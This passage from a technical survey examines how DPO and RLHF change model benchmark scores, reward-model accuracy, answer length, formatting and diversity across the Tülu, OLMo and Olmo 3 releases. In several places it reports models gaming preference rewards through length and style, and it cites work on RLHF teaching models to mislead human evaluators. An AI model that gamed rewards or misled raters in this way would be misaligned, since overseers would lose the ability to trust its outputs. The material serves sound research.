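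The average scores make the gains from DPO look more widespread than they were. At 70B, DPO raised the average of Lambert and colleagues' 12 tests by 3.6 points, and more than half of that increase came from a 23.3-point rise on AlpacaEval 2. At 405B, the average excluding safety rose by 2.7 points, but it would have risen by only 0.6 if AlpacaEval 2 were also excluded. Safety scores fell by 2 to 6 points after DPO at all three sizes.

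The preference data for OLMo 2 came from a similar method, with about 367,000 pairs for the 7B model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports these scores after SFT and after DPO.

| Test | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 36.4 → 39.9 | 61.1 → 60.8 | 68.0 → 67.9 | 76.1 → 78.0 |
| PopQA | 12.7 → 12.3 | 23.6 → 23.5 | 29.4 → 29.0 | 35.4 → 36.4 |
| GSM8K | 52.1 → 59.0 | 74.6 → 82.6 | 76.3 → 82.3 | 78.4 → 85.7 |
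| MATH | 13.2 → 14.1 | 25.3 → 30.3 | 29.5 → 35.2 | 35.9 → 46.8 |
| IFEval | 50.5 → 67.1 | 66.9 → 73.0 | 68.6 → 80.2 | 72.4 → 83.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 2.4 → 9.5 | 10.2 → 27.9 | 11.5 → 38.3 | 16.9 → 44.1 |

The changes are more regular than in Tülu 3. GSM8K scores rose by 6 to 8 points at every size, and the gain on MATH grew with model size, from 1 point at 1B to 11 at 32B. PopQA scores never changed by more than a point, so whether preference tuning appears to improve capabilities depends on which benchmark is used.

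RLVR followed DPO and used prompts from the GSM8K and MATH training sets. Its reward depended on more than correctness. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* repeated this stage and gave no reward to any reply that did not reach its end marker, even if it contained the right answer. A model can therefore increase its reward by learning to finish its replies.

These changes took very little computing. *mSFT* (2026) estimates that post-training used between 0.3% and 0.5% of the total for OLMo 2, and that SFT used about 3% of that. For the 7B model, SFT would then be about 1/6,000 of all the computing. That fits the view that post-training mostly draws on what the model learned in pretraining, although a small amount of training on well-chosen examples could still teach it something new.

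### Olmo 3: preferences between a strong model and a weak one

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) tried to raise capabilities with preference tuning. Their Think models write a long chain of reasoning before answering, and their Instruct models answer directly. For the Think models, the chosen answer in each preference pair came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about one-fiftieth the size. No person or language model compared the two answers. The team filtered the chosen answers for topic and for mentions of other developers' models, but did not filter the rejected ones, reasoning that a wrong answer can make a useful contrast.

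With this method, correctness strongly predicts which answer is chosen, even though the chosen answer need not be correct. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the large Qwen model scored 71.0% and the small one 15.2%. If the two models' results on a problem of that difficulty are independent, only the chosen answer is right in 0.71 × 0.848 ≈ 60% of pairs, and only the rejected answer is right in 0.29 × 0.152 ≈ 4%. When exactly one answer is correct, the training therefore favors it about 14 times out of 15. People choosing between answers from two similar models would give a much weaker signal of correctness.

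For the Instruct models, the team added multi-turn conversations and preference pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged. The first judged pairs gave no improvement, perhaps because most of the answers came from strong models and were too similar. The team then included answers from weaker models in every set and used the worst answer as the rejected one.

The table gives scores after SFT, after DPO and after the final reinforcement learning stage. The 32B columns are for the later 3.1 versions. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, and IFBench is similar to IFEval but harder, with instructions the model was not trained on.

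| Test | Think 7B | Think 32B | Instruct 7B | Instruct 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 74.9 → 74.8 → 77.8 | 85.3 → 85.2 → 86.4 | 67.1 → 69.1 → 69.1 | 79.0 → 81.9 → 80.9 |
| PopQA | 20.8 → 24.7 → 23.7 | 33.1 → 37.0 → 30.9 | 16.5 → 20.7 → 14.1 | 23.7 → 28.5 → 25.0 |
| MATH | 94.4 → 92.4 → 95.1 | 95.6 → 95.9 → 96.2 | 65.1 → 79.6 → 87.3 | 74.4 → 86.6 → 93.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 → 62.7 → 64.6 | 66.2 → 70.7 → 78.1 | 7.2 → 20.4 → 32.5 | 8.2 → 23.3 → 57.9 |
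| HumanEval+ | 88.2 → 91.4 → 89.9 | 90.0 → 91.6 → 91.5 | 69.8 → 72.9 → 77.2 | 80.8 → 85.7 → 86.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 → 75.1 → 75.2 | 75.8 → 81.9 → 83.3 | 20.0 → 18.8 → 29.5 | 35.4 → 49.6 → 54.7 |
| IFEval | 77.9 → 75.9 → 88.2 | 83.9 → 80.6 → 93.8 | 81.7 → 82.0 → 85.6 | 87.7 → 87.3 → 88.8 |
| IFBench | 30.0 → 28.3 → 41.6 | 37.0 → 34.4 → 68.1 | 27.4 → 29.3 → 32.3 | 29.7 → 36.3 → 39.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 → 50.6 → 52.1 | 69.1 → 78.6 → 69.1 | 21.8 → 43.3 → 40.9 | 42.2 → 69.7 → 59.8 |

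DPO raised the Think models' scores by about 5 points on AIME 2025 and by 6 or 7 on LiveCodeBench. Their instruction following got slightly worse and then improved greatly in the last stage.

An experiment on a development version of the 7B Think model tested whether the model benefited simply from seeing Qwen's good answers. Further SFT on the chosen answers alone lowered the average of ten tests from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the same answers, paired with the weak model's answers, raised it to 72.9. On AIME 2025, the SFT version lost 6 points and the DPO version gained 7.5. Ettinger and colleagues think the chosen answers were worse than the examples the model had already trained on, so imitating them could only hurt. If so, the gain from DPO must have come from the contrast between the paired answers. This is the best evidence in these releases that preference tuning can improve reasoning in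 a way that more SFT on the same answers cannot.

The DPO model also beat the SFT model on AIME pass@k at every k up to 32. Ettinger and colleagues take this as a sign that the DPO model could solve problems the SFT model could not, but the SFT model might have solved them with more than 32 attempts.

The Instruct models' gains look much larger. The 32B model went from 8.2% on AIME 2025 after SFT to 23.3% after DPO and 57.9% at the end. But the team started the Instruct models' SFT from the Think SFT checkpoints, and the 32B Think checkpoint had scored 66.2%. The Instruct SFT used data without reasoning traces, and after training on direct answers the model apparently no longer worked through hard problems. The later stages recovered much of the lost score, but someone who saw only the Instruct scores might credit DPO and reinforcement learning with teaching the model competition mathematics.

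DPO left PopQA scores roughly flat in Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 but raised them by about 4 or 5 points in all four Olmo 3 models, far more than the run-to-run variation of 0.16. The final stage then reversed some or all of the gain. Models don't usually learn thousands of obscure facts in one short stage and forget them in the next, so new knowledge is an unlikely explanation. The models may have mentioned more possible answers after DPO, which would raise their scores because the scoring program looks for the reference answer in the reply. Preference tuning may also have made stored facts easier to retrieve. Reading the replies would show which explanation is right.

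### Dividing the gain between stages

Only the Tülu 2 experiments let us fairly divide the whole gain over the base model among the training stages. The Tülu 3 stage tables start with the SFT model's scores, and Ettinger and colleagues test base models on a separate suite, so subtracting a base score from a Think score would mix the effects of training with differences between the tests. For the newer models, it is more sensible to calculate how much each later stage added to the SFT model's scores.

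Those shares depend on how long each stage runs. DPO raised the 32B Think model's average on four mathematics tests by 2.4 points. In the first release, 750 steps of reinforcement learning then added 2.1 points, so DPO accounted for 53% of the gain after SFT. For version 3.1, the team extended the same run to 2,300 steps, which increased the gain from reinforcement learning to 5.1 points and cut DPO's share to 31%, although the DPO model had not changed. The extra steps also erased all of DPO's gain on AlpacaEval 2.

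The gain measured at each stage could also depend on the order of the stages, since the first might produce improvements that either could have made. Ettinger and colleagues checked this at 7B by running reinforcement learning with and without DPO before it. The average score on ten tests was 70.1 after SFT, 72.7 with DPO added, 71.9 with only reinforcement learning added, and 74.1 with both. DPO therefore added 2.6 points without reinforcement learning and 2.2 with it. The gains from the two stages overlapped only slightly, though these were single runs and differences of a few tenths mean little.

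The last stage of Olmo 3 doesn't isolate the effect of RLVR either, because about a fifth of its prompts are general chat. A language model scored the replies to those prompts, sometimes against a reference answer and sometimes without one. Part of the change in scores in the final column could therefore come from a reward much like the one in RLHF.

Tülu 2, Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 include 14 pairs of models that differ only by a DPO stage. AlpacaEval scores rose in all 14 pairs, by between 7 and 28 points. GSM8K scores rose in nine of the ten pairs that have them, and the average change across all ten was a gain of about 4 points. MMLU scores rose by an average of 1.4 points, with nearly all of the increase in models that reasoned before answering. IFEval scores rose in eight of 11 pairs and fell slightly in the rest. Coding gains were mostly small before Olmo 3. DPO therefore reliably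 improves chat ratings and often improves mathematics, while its effect on factual recall is small or hard to interpret.

These figures probably overstate the benefit of DPO a little, because the teams tried several training settings and kept the models that did best on their evaluation suites. If ten models are equally good and a test has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of the ten will score about 0.8 points above their average by luck. This kind of luck could account for some of the small changes in these tables, but not for the 8-point change on GSM8K.

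### Frontier models

Frontier developers have released much less of this evidence. Lambert and colleagues found that, as of 20 November 2024, none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena had public post-training data. A company can publish scores for each stage without releasing the data or the models, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT but not for GPT-4.

Even with open weights, outsiders can't run a simple before-and-after test on Qwen3 32B, one of the strongest open models of its size in 2025, because Alibaba didn't release its base model. Applying the Tülu and OLMo results to frontier models means assuming that much larger models, trained on undisclosed mixtures of human and machine feedback, respond in the same way. One reason for caution is that DPO lowered the MATH score of the 405B version of Tülu 3, although it raised the MATH scores of both smaller versions.

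## Why a preference reward need not favour the correct option

DPO raised chat ratings in all 14 of the Tülu and OLMo comparisons but usually moved MMLU scores by only a point or two, and GPT-4's average exam score hardly changed after RLHF. Part of the reason is that a preference reward measures which answers people prefer, so a correct answer gets extra reward only if those preferences depend on correctness.

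### From a rater's choice to a reward

Raters compare whole answers, mostly to open-ended requests. InstructGPT's customers, for example, asked for writing and ideas far more often than for facts. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (Kutalev and Markoff, 2024) lists, in order of importance, the criteria that raters at the Russian company SaluteDevices used for each of ten types of task. Truthfulness or accuracy appears in only four of the ten lists. It comes first for open questions but ranks below format and completeness for classification. For chat, the raters looked for empathy, interest and style, and did not require the better answer to be truthful.

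The reward is one number for the whole answer. If a rater picks one 200-word explanation of inflation over another, the label doesn't show whether the rater liked the definition, the example or the headings. The reward model has to infer that from thousands of other choices, and it will learn to penalize a false sentence only if answers containing such sentences tend to lose comparisons. Lambert describes preference tuning as "largely about style", with a smaller gain in capabilities.

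How much a preference reward favours the correct answer depends on how many raters notice the error and care about it. Take two answers that are alike except that one is wrong. If one rater in ten spots the mistake and the other nine choose at random, the correct answer wins 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, its reward is then higher by log(0.55/0.45), or 0.2. If one rater in fifty spots the mistake, the difference is 0.04. If no rater spots it, the difference is zero, however serious the mistake is.

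Human approval can diverge from correctness. In one experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) replaced the usual reward with one that tracked true correctness. The model gave more correct answers, but when people evaluated its answers to 160 questions, their approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the reward did not improve the model's explanations, and unconvinced evaluators often marked themselves unsure. A reward model fitted to their judgements would have left much of the gain in correctness unrewarded.

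Few training prompts look like exam questions, so a reward model is rarely trained on pairs of answers that differ mainly in the option letter. Its scores for such answers have to generalize from comparisons of emails, summaries and advice.

People usually want right answers, and a reward model can learn to favour them. But the objective doesn't guarantee that the correct option gets a higher reward, so researchers have to measure whether it does.

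### A worked question

The size of the premium matters because of how RLHF converts rewards into probabilities. For each prompt x, the distribution that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty is

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) over all possible answers, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The proof takes one line. For a single prompt, the RLHF objective can be rewritten as

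E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = β log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π\* )

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π\*, so no other distribution does as well.

In an invented multiple-choice question, the model before RLHF gives the correct option a probability of 0.40, one wrong option 0.45, and the other two 0.10 and 0.05. With β at 0.1, the optimum is as follows:

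| Reward | Correct option | Rival | Third option | Fourth option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all four | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 extra for the correct option | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 extra for the correct option | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 extra for the rival | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

If all four options earn the same reward, however high, the model's top choice stays wrong, because the same factor multiplies every option's probability and cancels out. A reward premium of 0.01 for the correct option narrows the gap but leaves the rival ahead. A premium of 0.2 makes the correct option the clear favourite, although raters need to prefer it only 55% of the time. Giving the rival that 0.2 premium instead cuts the correct option's probability to 0.10.

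The correct option overtakes its rival once its premium exceeds β · log(0.45/0.40), or about 0.012, which corresponds to raters preferring the correct answer 50.3% of the time. If the base model had given the correct option a probability of 0.05 and the rival 0.80, the premium would have to be 0.28, or a 57% preference. A very weak preference can therefore change the model's top answer to a close question, from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The effect on an exam score depends on whether the premium falls on the correct option more often than on its rivals.

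A reward for style alone can also raise or lower accuracy, depending on which answers have the style that raters like. Suppose raters care only about a confident tone, and a confident answer earns an extra 0.2 whichever option it names. If the model sounds equally confident about all four options, their shares don't change. If it sounds confident in 30% of the answers that name the correct option, 70% of those that name the rival and half of the rest, the correct option's share falls from 0.40 to 0.27 and the rival's rises to 0.58. If we swap the 30% and the 70%, the correct option's share rises from 0.40 to 0.53.

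The example treats each option as a single answer, but a real model can phrase each option in many ways, with different rewards. It assumes that the reward model reproduces the raters' preferences exactly and that training reaches the optimum. It also assumes that training rewards answers to the exam question directly, but most exam questions never appear in RLHF, so any change in the model's answers to them comes from what it learned on other prompts.

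### How often reward models score the correct answer higher

Meta kept 1,000 comparisons from each batch out of training to test its Llama 2 reward models. The helpfulness model agreed with the raters on 63.2% of pairs. Agreement was 80.7% where the rater had called one answer "significantly better", 67.5% for "better", 60.9% for "slightly better" and 54.7% for "negligibly better" or unsure. GPT-4, asked to choose the better answer, agreed with the raters on 58.6% of pairs.

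These figures measure agreement with raters, who may be wrong. They still matter for exam questions, because a rater who doesn't know the subject will probably find two answers about equally good if they differ only in the option they name, and Meta's model did little better than chance on close pairs. Meta started its reward models from chat model checkpoints to give them the chat model's knowledge. A reward model that lacks a fact can't detect errors about it, and might favour a fluent but made-up answer.

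Kutalev and Markoff got worse results when they tested a preference model on answers written by the model they wanted to tune. When human assessors preferred the shorter answer, the preference model agreed with them at most half the time on eight of the ten task types. On open questions, for which truthfulness was the assessors' first criterion, it agreed with them on 50.0% of pairs where they preferred the shorter answer and 53.8% of pairs where they preferred the longer one.

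However, the preference model had been trained on other models' answers. On test pairs from its own dataset, its agreement on open questions was 68.8% when the better answer was shorter and 78.5% when it was longer. It had evidently learned something besides length, but much of that did not transfer to a new model's answers. Developers who train a reward model on public comparisons of other chatbots' answers take the same risk.

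In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested reward models on exam questions. They had four language models answer questions from several benchmarks 32 times each, and checked every answer against the benchmark's key. They mostly dropped questions that a model got right less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. From the rest, they drew pairs of answers by the same model, one correct and one incorrect. They then recorded how often each reward model scored the correct answer higher, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing.

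On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the nine reward models scored between 54% and 77%, averaging 66%. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, they scored between 53% and 59%, averaging 56%. They did best on competition mathematics, averaging 70%. A baseline that judged answers by verbosity scored 48% on both MMLU-Pro and GPQA, so longer answers to these questions were no more likely to be right.

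All nine reward models therefore favoured correct answers to some extent. To estimate roughly how much that could raise an exam score, suppose the model gives two options similar probabilities on a fifth of the questions, and its top choice is right on half of these. If RLHF made it follow the reward model's choice every time, its accuracy on those questions would rise from 50% to 56% at the GPQA average, or to 66% at the MMLU-Pro average. The whole exam score would rise by 1.2 or 3.2 points. These estimates are generous, since the tuned model would have to apply the reward model's choices to questions it never saw in training. GPT-4's exam average had a margin of error of more than 2 points, so a gain of 1.2 points could easily have gone undetected.

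Developers' choices can also keep benchmark scores flat. Kutalev and Markoff tracked MMLU, GSM8K and other tests while running PPO, and used any decline as a signal to stop early. When they used DPO, they sent a model to human assessors only if its scores had not fallen. A flat score after such a process is weak evidence of what longer training with the same reward would have done.

Newer reward models detect errors better. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reward model can pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Its factuality questions use both ordinary answers and answers from models told to insert subtle errors, and include only answers whose accuracy two language models agreed on. The highest-scoring model overall, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, picked the accurate answer 84.6% of the time. An earlier Skywork model, also built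 on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 69.9%. The newer model scored 77.6% on mathematics and 66.3% on following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u.

The benchmark also uses questions with several right answers to test the size of the gaps between rewards. For example, "red" and "green" are both colors of the rainbow, so a good reward model should score them closer to each other than to a wrong answer. If "red" scored 0.2 higher than "green", training with β at 0.1 would multiply the odds of "red" over "green" by 7.4, making the model's answers less varied but no more correct.

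A high score on RewardBench 2 does not guarantee a good tuned model. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other tests, and the results correlated strongly (0.87) with the benchmark scores. They then ran PPO on the 8B Tülu 3 SFT model with 17 reward models. Those that scored between about 50 and 69 on the benchmark all produced similarly good models, about level with the DPO version. But some high-scoring reward models often failed to improve the tuned model because they came from a different starting model than the one in training. Choosing the best of 16 finished answers is much easier for a reward model than guiding thousands of updates while the answers keep changing.

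Reward models do much worse when the wrong answer is written in a more elaborate style than the right one. RM-Bench, another benchmark, has a right and a wrong answer to each prompt, each written in three styles of increasing length and formatting. This gives nine pairings per prompt (*Patterning in Practice*, 2026). In the three "hard" pairings, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five open reward models on the hard pairs. Accuracy averaged 52.5%, barely above chance, and ranged from 44.6% to 60.0%.

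Liu and colleagues then showed that the reward models had more information about the right answer than their scores reflected. A reward model of this kind computes a long list of numbers, h, from the prompt and answer, and multiplies each number by a weight to get the reward, r = w · h + b. The researchers found the direction C in which h tends to move as a feature such as length or confidence increases, and reduced the weights along it:

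w′ = w − λ · (w · C) / (C · C) · C

At λ = 1, the change removes essentially all of the weights' component along C, and smaller values remove part of it. The method chooses which features to correct for each new dataset without looking at which answers are right. Combining several corrections raised average accuracy on the hard pairs from 52.5% to 60.8%, although only the final weights changed. The information behind this gain was already in h, but the original weights had let style outweigh it.

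Current reward models usually score correct answers somewhat higher than wrong ones, but the difference is small on hard exam questions and can disappear when the wrong answer looks better. Training on an ordinary chat reward should therefore change exam scores a little, and may lower them.

### When the preference pairs carry correctness

The best reply to these arguments is that developers need not use ordinary chat preferences. Preference tuning trains a model on whatever separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones, so a developer can choose pairs that differ mostly in correctness. Olmo 3's developers did this indirectly, by pairing a strong model's answers with a weak one's, and Olmo 3's scores on competition mathematics rose. Yamamoto and Kawahara did it directly, using questions whose answers they knew.

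The researchers began with Llama 3 8B Instruct and trained it further on synthetic text about 265 stories and articles from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test. This raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 56.2% on 4,609 four-option questions about the stories and articles, which the model answered without seeing the texts. The researchers then wrote new questions about the same texts and built about 52,600 preference pairs, each containing a correct reference answer and the model's own answer.

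Both answers were right in about two-thirds of the pairs. In one such pair, the question is how Charlie, the last man alive, responds to seeing the Chrysler Building in a ruined city. The reference answer is 76 words long and ends with option C, and the model's answer is 116 words long and also picks C. Ordinary DPO would lower the probability of the model's answer only because it doesn't read like the reference.

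To prevent this, the researchers reversed such pairs and gave them a weight w. A judge model (GPT-5 mini) found them by checking each rejected answer against the source text. The two losses were:

loss if the model's answer was wrong = −log σ( βΔ )

loss if the model's answer was right = −w · log σ( −βΔ ), with w = p / (1 − p)

Here Δ is the amount by which training has raised the log probability of the reference answer relative to the model's own, p is the share of pairs in which the model was wrong, and β was 0.1, as in the worked question. With p at one-third, w is one-half. In every three pairs, one pushes the model toward the reference style with a strength of 1 and two push it away with a strength of one-half each, so the pressure on style cancels. The pressure on facts remains, because only the pair with a wrong answer contains a real factual difference. The pressure on style cancels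 exactly only on average, at the start of training, and if the difference in style is much the same in every pair. The researchers also added a penalty that kept correct answers from becoming less likely than before.

On QuALITY, the method raised accuracy from 56.2% to 59.2%. Ordinary DPO's best scores ranged from 52.8% to 56.8% depending on the settings, so it never clearly beat the starting model. The method's 3-point gain is less secure than it looks because it comes from the best checkpoint of one run. Across three runs, the best checkpoints averaged 58.6%, but the final checkpoints averaged only 56.8%, less than a point above the starting model.

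The improved model's answers also averaged 200 words, up from 28, because it recalled parts of the story before choosing an option. On 443 questions, it was nearly always right where both the starting model and the ordinary DPO model were nearly always wrong, and the text it recalled typically contained the answer. The reverse happened on 303 questions, where it typically told a coherent but false version of the story. The method was designed to cancel out style, but it changed the style considerably, and this change seems to have helped the model recall facts it had already stored.

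The results on AToKE, a test of facts that change over time, are much clearer. In one item, the model has to name the club the footballer Brian Kidd played for in a given period. He played for Manchester United until 1974 and then for Arsenal. Yamamoto and Kawahara repeated the procedure on 8,819 such cases with three base models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Base model | After further pretraining | Ordinary DPO added | Style-debiased DPO added |
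|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.5 | 73.8 | 98.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.4 | 48.5 | 89.0 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 68.4 | 67.3 | 91.6 |

For each base model, both kinds of DPO started from the same checkpoint. Ordinary DPO harmed Qwen3 the most and Gemma the least. Qwen3's rejected answers were right 87% of the time, compared with only 27% for Gemma's, as expected if the harm comes from making correct answers less likely. Each result comes from a single run, and a language model graded the answers, but differences of 10 or 20 points across some 35,000 questions are unlikely to be noise.

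These experiments show that a preference loss can greatly improve factual accuracy, but they provide much weaker evidence about the effects of human feedback. The labels came from known facts rather than raters' choices, which makes the training signal closer to that of RLVR. The preference pairs also covered the same facts as the test, usually in different words. A company that collects votes on everyday chats has no reference answers for most of them and doesn't know which facts its users will ask about next.

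Yamamoto and Kawahara also ran six general benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, before and after the preference stage. The average fell by 0.8 points in the QuALITY experiment and by 1.3 in the AToKE experiment with Llama. The further pretraining had already lowered it by 6.3 and 7.2 points, mostly because of GSM8K. Half of the preference data in the QuALITY run was general-purpose pairs meant to prevent forgetting, which probably helped to keep the later declines small. On MMLU alone, scores fell by 0.2 and 0.9 points during the preference stage. In the AToKE run, the same stage raised accuracy by almost 10 points on the facts its pairs covered.

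## How preference tuning changes the text, and how that moves ratings

Preference tuning can leave a model's exam scores nearly unchanged while doubling the length of its answers. Raters often prefer longer answers, so the extra length can raise a model's rating by itself. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of RLHF's apparent benefit came from length.

### Longer answers

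The researchers ran PPO on 7B Llama models with three sets of preference data. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to open questions. In Stack, upvotes on Stack Exchange determined the better of two technical answers. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies in a conversation, with different instructions that made one less helpful.

PPO raised the average reward on all three. To separate the effect of length from other changes, Singhal and colleagues grouped the answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared rewards before and after PPO within each group. Suppose short answers earn a reward of 0 and long ones earn 1. If training raises the share of long answers from 20% to 80%, the average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.8, even though answers of any given length earn the same reward as before. The gain within each group is zero, so length accounts for the whole increase.

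The table shows how much of the reward gain remained within the length groups and how often simulated raters, built on OpenAI's models, preferred each method's answers to the SFT model's.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens, SFT → PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain left at equal length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate, ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
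| Win rate, PPO rewarded only for length | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of 8 SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Length accounted for about 98% of the reward gain on WebGPT, 73% on RLCD and 47% on Stack. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few of the PPO answers were as short as the SFT model's. With a KL penalty three times as strong, PPO lengthened the answers much less, but length still accounted for 85% of the gain. On Stack, the SFT answers were already close to the length limit, so PPO could gain less reward by lengthening them.

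For the length-only runs, the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula:

reward = 1 − | length / target − 1 |

On WebGPT, the length-only reward gives 1 to an answer that hits the 156-token target and 0.5 to one of 78 tokens, whatever its content. Models trained this way won about as often as models trained with a real reward model. Singhal and colleagues point out that the simulated raters may favor length, but that can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, the length-only model's answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time, while the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%. Without the KL penalty, the length-only model's win rate on RLCD fell from 64% to 51%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the model has to reach the target by writing more descriptive answers.

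They traced the problem mainly to the reward models. On WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length was 0.72. When they balanced the training pairs so that the longer answer won no more often than the shorter one, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. The model had apparently learned little about those comparisons except which answer was longer.

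Some of the extra length did not improve ratings. Rescaling the WebGPT rewards during training cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and simulated raters still preferred the shorter answers 49% of the time against ordinary PPO. But on RLCD, the same change lowered the win rate to 41%. These were small models trained on preference datasets from 2021 and 2023, and the win rates would probably differ for a model trained on better comparisons.

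### Lists, bold type and dashes

Preference tuning often adds formatting as well as length. In Lambert's pair of Tülu 3 answers about RLHF, the SFT version has no list items or bold phrases, while the DPO version has 13 list items and 15 bold phrases, even though the developers used a form of DPO that controls for length.

*How RLHF works, part 2*, a 2024 article in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, traces such habits to the preference data. In many public datasets, the preferred answers were chosen by a model such as GPT-4, which tends to favor text in its own style. Most of the preferred answers therefore came from OpenAI's models or resembled their writing, while many of the rejected ones came from weaker open models. DPO teaches a model the length and layout of the preferred answers along with their content. If raters consistently chose plain paragraphs, the same algorithm would teach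 a model to use fewer lists.

Post-training can reduce formatting. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) had the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B each write essays on ten everyday topics. The base model used 28 Markdown features (headings, bullet points, bold text and numbered lists) in 8,186 words, and the Instruct model used five in 9,241 words. The base model also used four em dashes, while the Instruct model used none.

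This was a small test, and the counts vary from run to run. In a separate experiment in the same paper, the Instruct model used 1.91 Markdown features per 1,000 words, about three and a half times its rate in the comparison with the base model but still below the base model's 3.4. Freeburg attributes the drop to RLHF, but the comparison covers all of Meta's post-training, so SFT may have caused some or all of it.

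Freeburg also compared instruction-tuned models from several companies. When asked for a 1,000-word essay, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used about six Markdown features per 1,000 words, while the newer GPT-5.4 used none. Adding a request for plain prose removed all formatting from 11 of the 12 models' essays. Heavy formatting is therefore mostly a default that a developer or user can change, but some stylistic traits are harder to remove. GPT-4.1 still used 9.1 em dashes per 1,000 words after the request for plain prose, compared with an average of 3.2 in eight published human essays.

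### Less variety, but more usable answers

A loss of variety shows up only when a model answers the same prompt many times, whereas length and formatting are visible in a single answer. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared SFT with RLHF on summarization and instruction following, using two base models. RLHF significantly reduced output diversity on a variety of measures. But it also generalized better than SFT to new inputs, especially those less like the training data. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff between generalization and diversity.

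The usual measures of diversity reward any difference between outputs, including differences between bad ones. A model that writes random tokens would score very well. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore counted only differences between answers of adequate quality. They gave models 108 open-ended programming prompts, which described a function's input but not what the function should do, and sampled 32 programs for each. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something. Two programs counted as the same if they gave the same outputs, however different their code looked. In its simplest form, the measure is

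effective diversity = number of distinct valid programs / number of programs sampled

Suppose an SFT model and a preference-tuned model each write 32 programs. The SFT model writes 10 valid programs, all distinct, and the tuned model writes 24, of which 16 are distinct. A third of the tuned model's valid programs are repeats, but its effective diversity (distinct valid programs as a share of all programs written) is 50%, compared with 31% for the SFT model. A programmer looking for ideas would get more from the tuned model.

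Shypula and colleagues found this pattern when they compared Tülu models after SFT and after preference tuning. On the programming prompts, the preference-tuned models' effective diversity was 0.77 standard deviations higher than the SFT models', because many more of their programs were valid. Among valid programs alone, the preference-tuned models' diversity was 1.31 standard deviations lower. Kirk and colleagues' result is compatible with this one, since tuning can make a model repeat itself more while also making more of its answers usable.

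Preference tuning may not account for all of the gain. The largest gains appeared in comparisons between SFT and reinforcement learning. Because the paper compares models only within the same post-training family, those comparisons come from Tülu 3, whose reinforcement learning stage used verifiable rewards. DPO alone raised effective diversity on the programming prompts by 0.39 standard deviations, but this was not statistically significant. On 100 creative writing prompts, the gain from DPO was larger (0.96) and statistically significant, but a language model judged the quality of those stories. If the judge favored the style of preference-tuned models, it would have overstated their effective diversity.

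### Estimating a rating with style held fixed

Length can strongly affect a model's rating on AlpacaEval. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested the benchmark's baseline model against itself with different prompts. It won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. Changing the prompt, without any training, therefore moved the win rate by 41 points, more than any AlpacaEval gain from DPO in the Tülu and OLMo releases.

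The researchers then estimated what each score would be if both models' answers were the same length. They fitted this equation to the judge's past decisions:

P(model wins) = σ( model term + length term + instruction term )

As before, σ turns any number into a probability. The model term measures the model's quality relative to the baseline, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The length term is a fitted number times tanh(d), where d is the difference in length divided by its standard deviation. Because tanh levels off, making an already very long answer longer barely changes this term. After fitting the equation, the researchers set the length term to zero and averaged the predicted win rate over all the instructions.

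Suppose the model term is −0.4 and the length term is 0.6 on an instruction of average difficulty. The judge would prefer the model's answer to the baseline's with probability σ(0.2), or 55%. If the two answers were the same length, the probability would fall to σ(−0.4), or 40%, and the judge would favor the baseline.

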